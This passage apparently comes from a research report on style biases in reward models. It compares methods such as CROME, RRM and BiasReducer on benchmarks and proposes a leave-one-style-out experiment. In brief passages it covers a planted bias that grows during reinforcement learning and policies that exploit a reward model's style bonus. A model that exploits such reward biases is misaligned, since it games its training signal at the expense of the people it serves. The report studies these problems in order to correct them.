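| Flipped pairs, lists only | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 39% |
| Flipped pairs, half lists and half headings | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 18% |
| Content pairs | 1 | 1.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 9% |

Adding tied pairs that differ only in their use of lists reduces the reward model's bonus for lists but increases its bonus for headings. Chosen answers in the ordinary data still have more formatting than their content accounts for. With a smaller weight on lists, the model fits more of that difference through its weight on headings. If lists and headings occurred independently, the heading weight would fall slightly.

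With flipped pairs, the weights on headings and content both rise, and the balance shifts slightly toward content. A plain correct answer would then beat a wrong one with headings by a wider margin, even though the bonus for headings had grown. A test that only sets correctness against a style can't separate the change in content weight from the change in heading weight.

Content pairs halve the weights on both styles, even though no one specified either one. This is the strongest theoretical argument for CROME's approach, but it depends on both styles being correlated with content.

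A neural network may not follow this pattern. If it represents lists and headings through a single internal feature for Markdown, training against lists will lower the reward bonus for both. If it represents them separately, the bonus can shift from lists to headings. Transfer from lists to headings therefore seems more likely than transfer from lists to flattery, but this is an untested guess.

### CROME on changes it never trained on

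The most favourable evidence comes from reWordBench, which alters RewardBench comparisons in 23 ways meant to leave the right ranking unchanged. The changes include paraphrasing, odd punctuation, misplaced characters and irrelevant code. Srivastava and colleagues had not trained CROME on any of them. CROME's pairwise model scored 73.1%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for the plain reward model. Among Bradley–Terry models, CROME scored 69.8%, RRM 65.7% and the plain reward model 61.5%.

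CROME beat RRM on 21 of the 23 changes, with a median gain of 5.6 points. The average gain was higher, at 9.1 points, because a few gains were very large. The three largest were 50.7, 50.1 and 28.0 points, on changes labelled "jb", evidently jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). They account for 5.6 of the 9.1 points, consistent with CROME's advantage on safety. The fourth-largest gain, 24.5 points, was on "swap_format", which, judging by its name, is the change closest to this report's subject.

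Accuracy improved on nearly all the changes, and the two that got worse both concern code. It fell by 0.6 points when the code was minified (compressed by removing spaces and shortening names) and by 31.1 points when extra code was appended to an answer. Appended code was again the worst case, at 17.7 points below RRM, when a weaker language model wrote CROME's rewrites, so the large drop is unlikely to be chance. A reward model trained to notice added and missing material may treat the extra code as part of the answer.

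CROME was already 5.3 points ahead of RRM on the unaltered RewardBench, so Srivastava and colleagues also calculated the share of its original accuracy that each model lost. CROME lost 19.8% and RRM 21.5%. If CROME had lost as large a share as RRM, it would still have scored about 71.5%. Most of its lead therefore comes from higher accuracy in general, and only a point or two comes from greater stability when the text changes.

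The comparison of pair types supports this reading. The figures are leads over RRM on reWordBench, in percentage points.

| Pairs used by CROME | Lead over RRM |
|---|---|
| Content pairs only | 9.2 |
| Content pairs and ties under unrelated prompts | 8.1 |
| Content pairs and paraphrase ties | 9.9 |
| Content pairs and aligned ties | 12.5 |
| Content pairs and a mixture of unrelated and aligned ties | 11.3 |

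Standard CROME's lead here comes entirely from its content pairs; its ties under unrelated prompts, which are meant to neutralise unnamed styles, add nothing. Aligned ties, in which two answers to the same prompt match in content but differ in style, add 3.3 points. The ranking was different on RewardBench, so a developer who chose ties by RewardBench score alone would have missed this gain.

Better ordinary data helped at least as much as CROME did. A plain reward model trained on 20,000 Skywork prompts scored 76.4% on reWordBench, compared with 73.1% for CROME trained on UltraFeedback. Adding CROME's pairs to the Skywork data raised the score to 81.6%. More data of the same kind made little difference, much as Joshi and He found. RRM gained less than a point from 50% more examples, and CROME did as well with two thirds of its data as with all of it.

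These results show that the benefits of CROME extend beyond the text it trained on. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs it was slightly less accurate than the plain model (74.0% against 74.6%), so the improvement appears only on unfamiliar data. But most of the 23 changes are disturbances that no annotator would reward. A reward model can learn to ignore misplaced characters and still give higher scores to a style that was common in the chosen answers and missing from the constructed pairs.

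### What happens when the builder names the styles

Srivastava and colleagues also built a version of CROME around five fixed styles: emojis, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. It did considerably worse than CROME on RewardBench. The gap appears to average 4.6 points in their chart, with the largest differences on Safety (7.4) and Chat Hard (7.1).

This is weak evidence against repairing styles one by one. RewardBench doesn't isolate styles, so the comparison doesn't test whether the control would have failed on a sixth style. CROME also usually labels an answer improved on an attribute as the winner. If the control kept that rule, its pairs trained the reward model to favour emojis or length rather than ignore them. Either way, the control had no pairs about accuracy or relevance, which probably helped CROME most on these sections. A fairer control would label the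 same style edits as ties and add them to the content pairs.

The Skywork models are another apparent counterexample. Their training data included OffsetBias pairs, yet the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time. *DynaCF* lists RM-Bench Hard scores of 46.6% and 54.9% for two Skywork reward models. It doesn't give their version numbers, so they may have been trained on an earlier release of the data.

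Neither figure shows that the pairs failed to transfer. People preferred structured answers just as often, and the OffsetBias pairs made up only 11% of the Skywork data. In the earlier linear example with one style, flipped pairs in that proportion would lower the style weight only from 0.40 to 0.17, even if every pair targeted the right style. The models also still preferred longer answers far more often than people did, although length was among the biases OffsetBias targeted, so some bias remained even for a style the pairs covered. To learn whether the pairs helped with other styles, someone would have to train the same model with and without them.

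Bharadwaj and colleagues also pooled 500 flipped pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, trained on the combined set, and tested on the same three styles.

| Style | Preferred before | After training on this style alone | After pooled training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 44.9% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 21.7% | about 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | about 31% | 38.5% | – |

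Pooling worked nearly as well as separate training for length and jargon, even though it used fewer flipped pairs for each style, and RewardBench accuracy fell by only about 0.9 points. The three sets of pairs may have reinforced one another, or 500 pairs may be enough. Testing the pooled model on structure and flattery, which it wasn't trained on, would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the published test covers only the three pooled styles.

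In the September 2026 BiasReducer study, Liu and colleagues further trained five existing reward models, either on pairs that varied named attributes such as length and confidence or with RRM's method, whose pairs don't target named attributes. They also tested their own method, which edits only the final layer, which produces the score. For each named attribute, the method finds a direction in the network's internal representation and reduces that direction's influence on the score. It then uses a new dataset's answers and their scores, but not its labels, to choose which edits to apply.

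| Method | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Pairs with named attributes | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| RRM's method | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer, several edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

RRM's method did slightly better on average than the named pairs, but which did better depended on the model. On RM-Mistral-7B, the named pairs raised scores more on all three benchmarks, including by 15.0 points versus 7.2 on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of human votes in which style and preference conflict. Penalizing style would also raise scores on comparisons like these, so the gains don't establish better judgement.

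More direct evidence on transfer comes from Liu and colleagues, who took the single edit that worked best on their source data and applied it to every benchmark. It raised the score on RM-Bench Hard by 6.6 points but on JudgeBiasBench by only 1.0, whereas an edit chosen for each benchmark raised the JudgeBiasBench score by 6.0. Correcting one attribute evidently left other biases in place. However, they edited a finished model, and the gains from training on pairs might extend to more biases.

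RRM has passed one test on a style its builder never named, the planted opening phrase described earlier. Optimisation is a harder test. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that an RRM reward model slowed the growth of a planted bias during reinforcement learning but did not stop it.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would leave out one style at a time. It could use six styles that ordinary preference data reward, for example lists, headings, length, jargon, flattery and emojis. For each style $k$, it would compare three reward models trained from the same starting point: one with extra ordinary pairs, one with constructed pairs for all six styles, and one with constructed pairs for every style except $k$. All three need the same number of added pairs, because otherwise a difference in quantity could be mistaken for a difference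 in variety. Joshi and He kept their total fixed for this reason.

Let $B_k$ be the score bonus for style $k$ divided by the score gap between correct and wrong answers in the same style. The transfer to the missing style is then

$$T_k = \frac{B_k^{\text{none}} - B_k^{\text{all but } k}}{B_k^{\text{none}} - B_k^{\text{all}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the other styles' pairs corrected the bias toward style $k$ as well as its own pairs would have. Zero means no transfer, and a negative value means the bias grew. With lists and headings as the only two styles, the linear example gives 0.15 for flipped pairs and −0.66 for ties. The ratio is meaningful only if training on all six styles clearly reduces $B_k$ and the style's original bonus exceeds what people's preferences justify.

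A language model that adds a list to a response will often add a heading too, so the rewrites can introduce a style $k$ that the training pairs were meant to exclude. The builder should measure style $k$ in every constructed pair and drop the pairs in which it differs. It would also help to leave out related styles together. If the reward model improves on headings when the added pairs include lists, but not when they exclude all Markdown, the gains extend only to closely related styles.

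The test sets must be larger than those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had fewer than 100 usable pairs per style. Estimating the difference between two preference rates near 50% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 770 pairs per model if the two samples are independent. Six styles require eight reward models, because the first two kinds can be shared across styles, and training each model three times makes 24 runs. Training is affordable, at about $7,200 if each run costs the $300 that Srivastava and colleagues estimate for one RRM run. Rewriting and human checks would add to that cost.

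The second stage is to train a language model against each reward model and count how often style $k$ appears in its answers. Fixed test pairs cover only the amounts of a style written into them, while an optimiser can go far beyond those amounts. In the BiasReducer study, reinforcement learning with the original Mistral reward model lengthened the answers of Qwen3-4B from 274 to 331 words and raised its verbosity rating from 0.53 to 0.74. With the edited reward model, the figures were 285 words and 0.58. Those edits targeted named attributes, so the test here would need to measure the style left out of training. If that style is headings, and they spread faster under the repaired reward model than under the unrepaired one, the repair has moved the bonus to headings.

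Some of the prompts should have checkable answers, such as maths problems, so that the researchers can see whether correctness rises with the score. They should also look for habits nobody had listed, for instance by having people compare answers from before and after training without being told what to look for.

A first test needs no new training, because Bharadwaj and colleagues already have test pairs for five styles and reward models repaired separately for each one. Scoring every model on every style would cover the twenty combinations missing from their main results. The test sets are small, but they would still reveal a large transfer or displacement.
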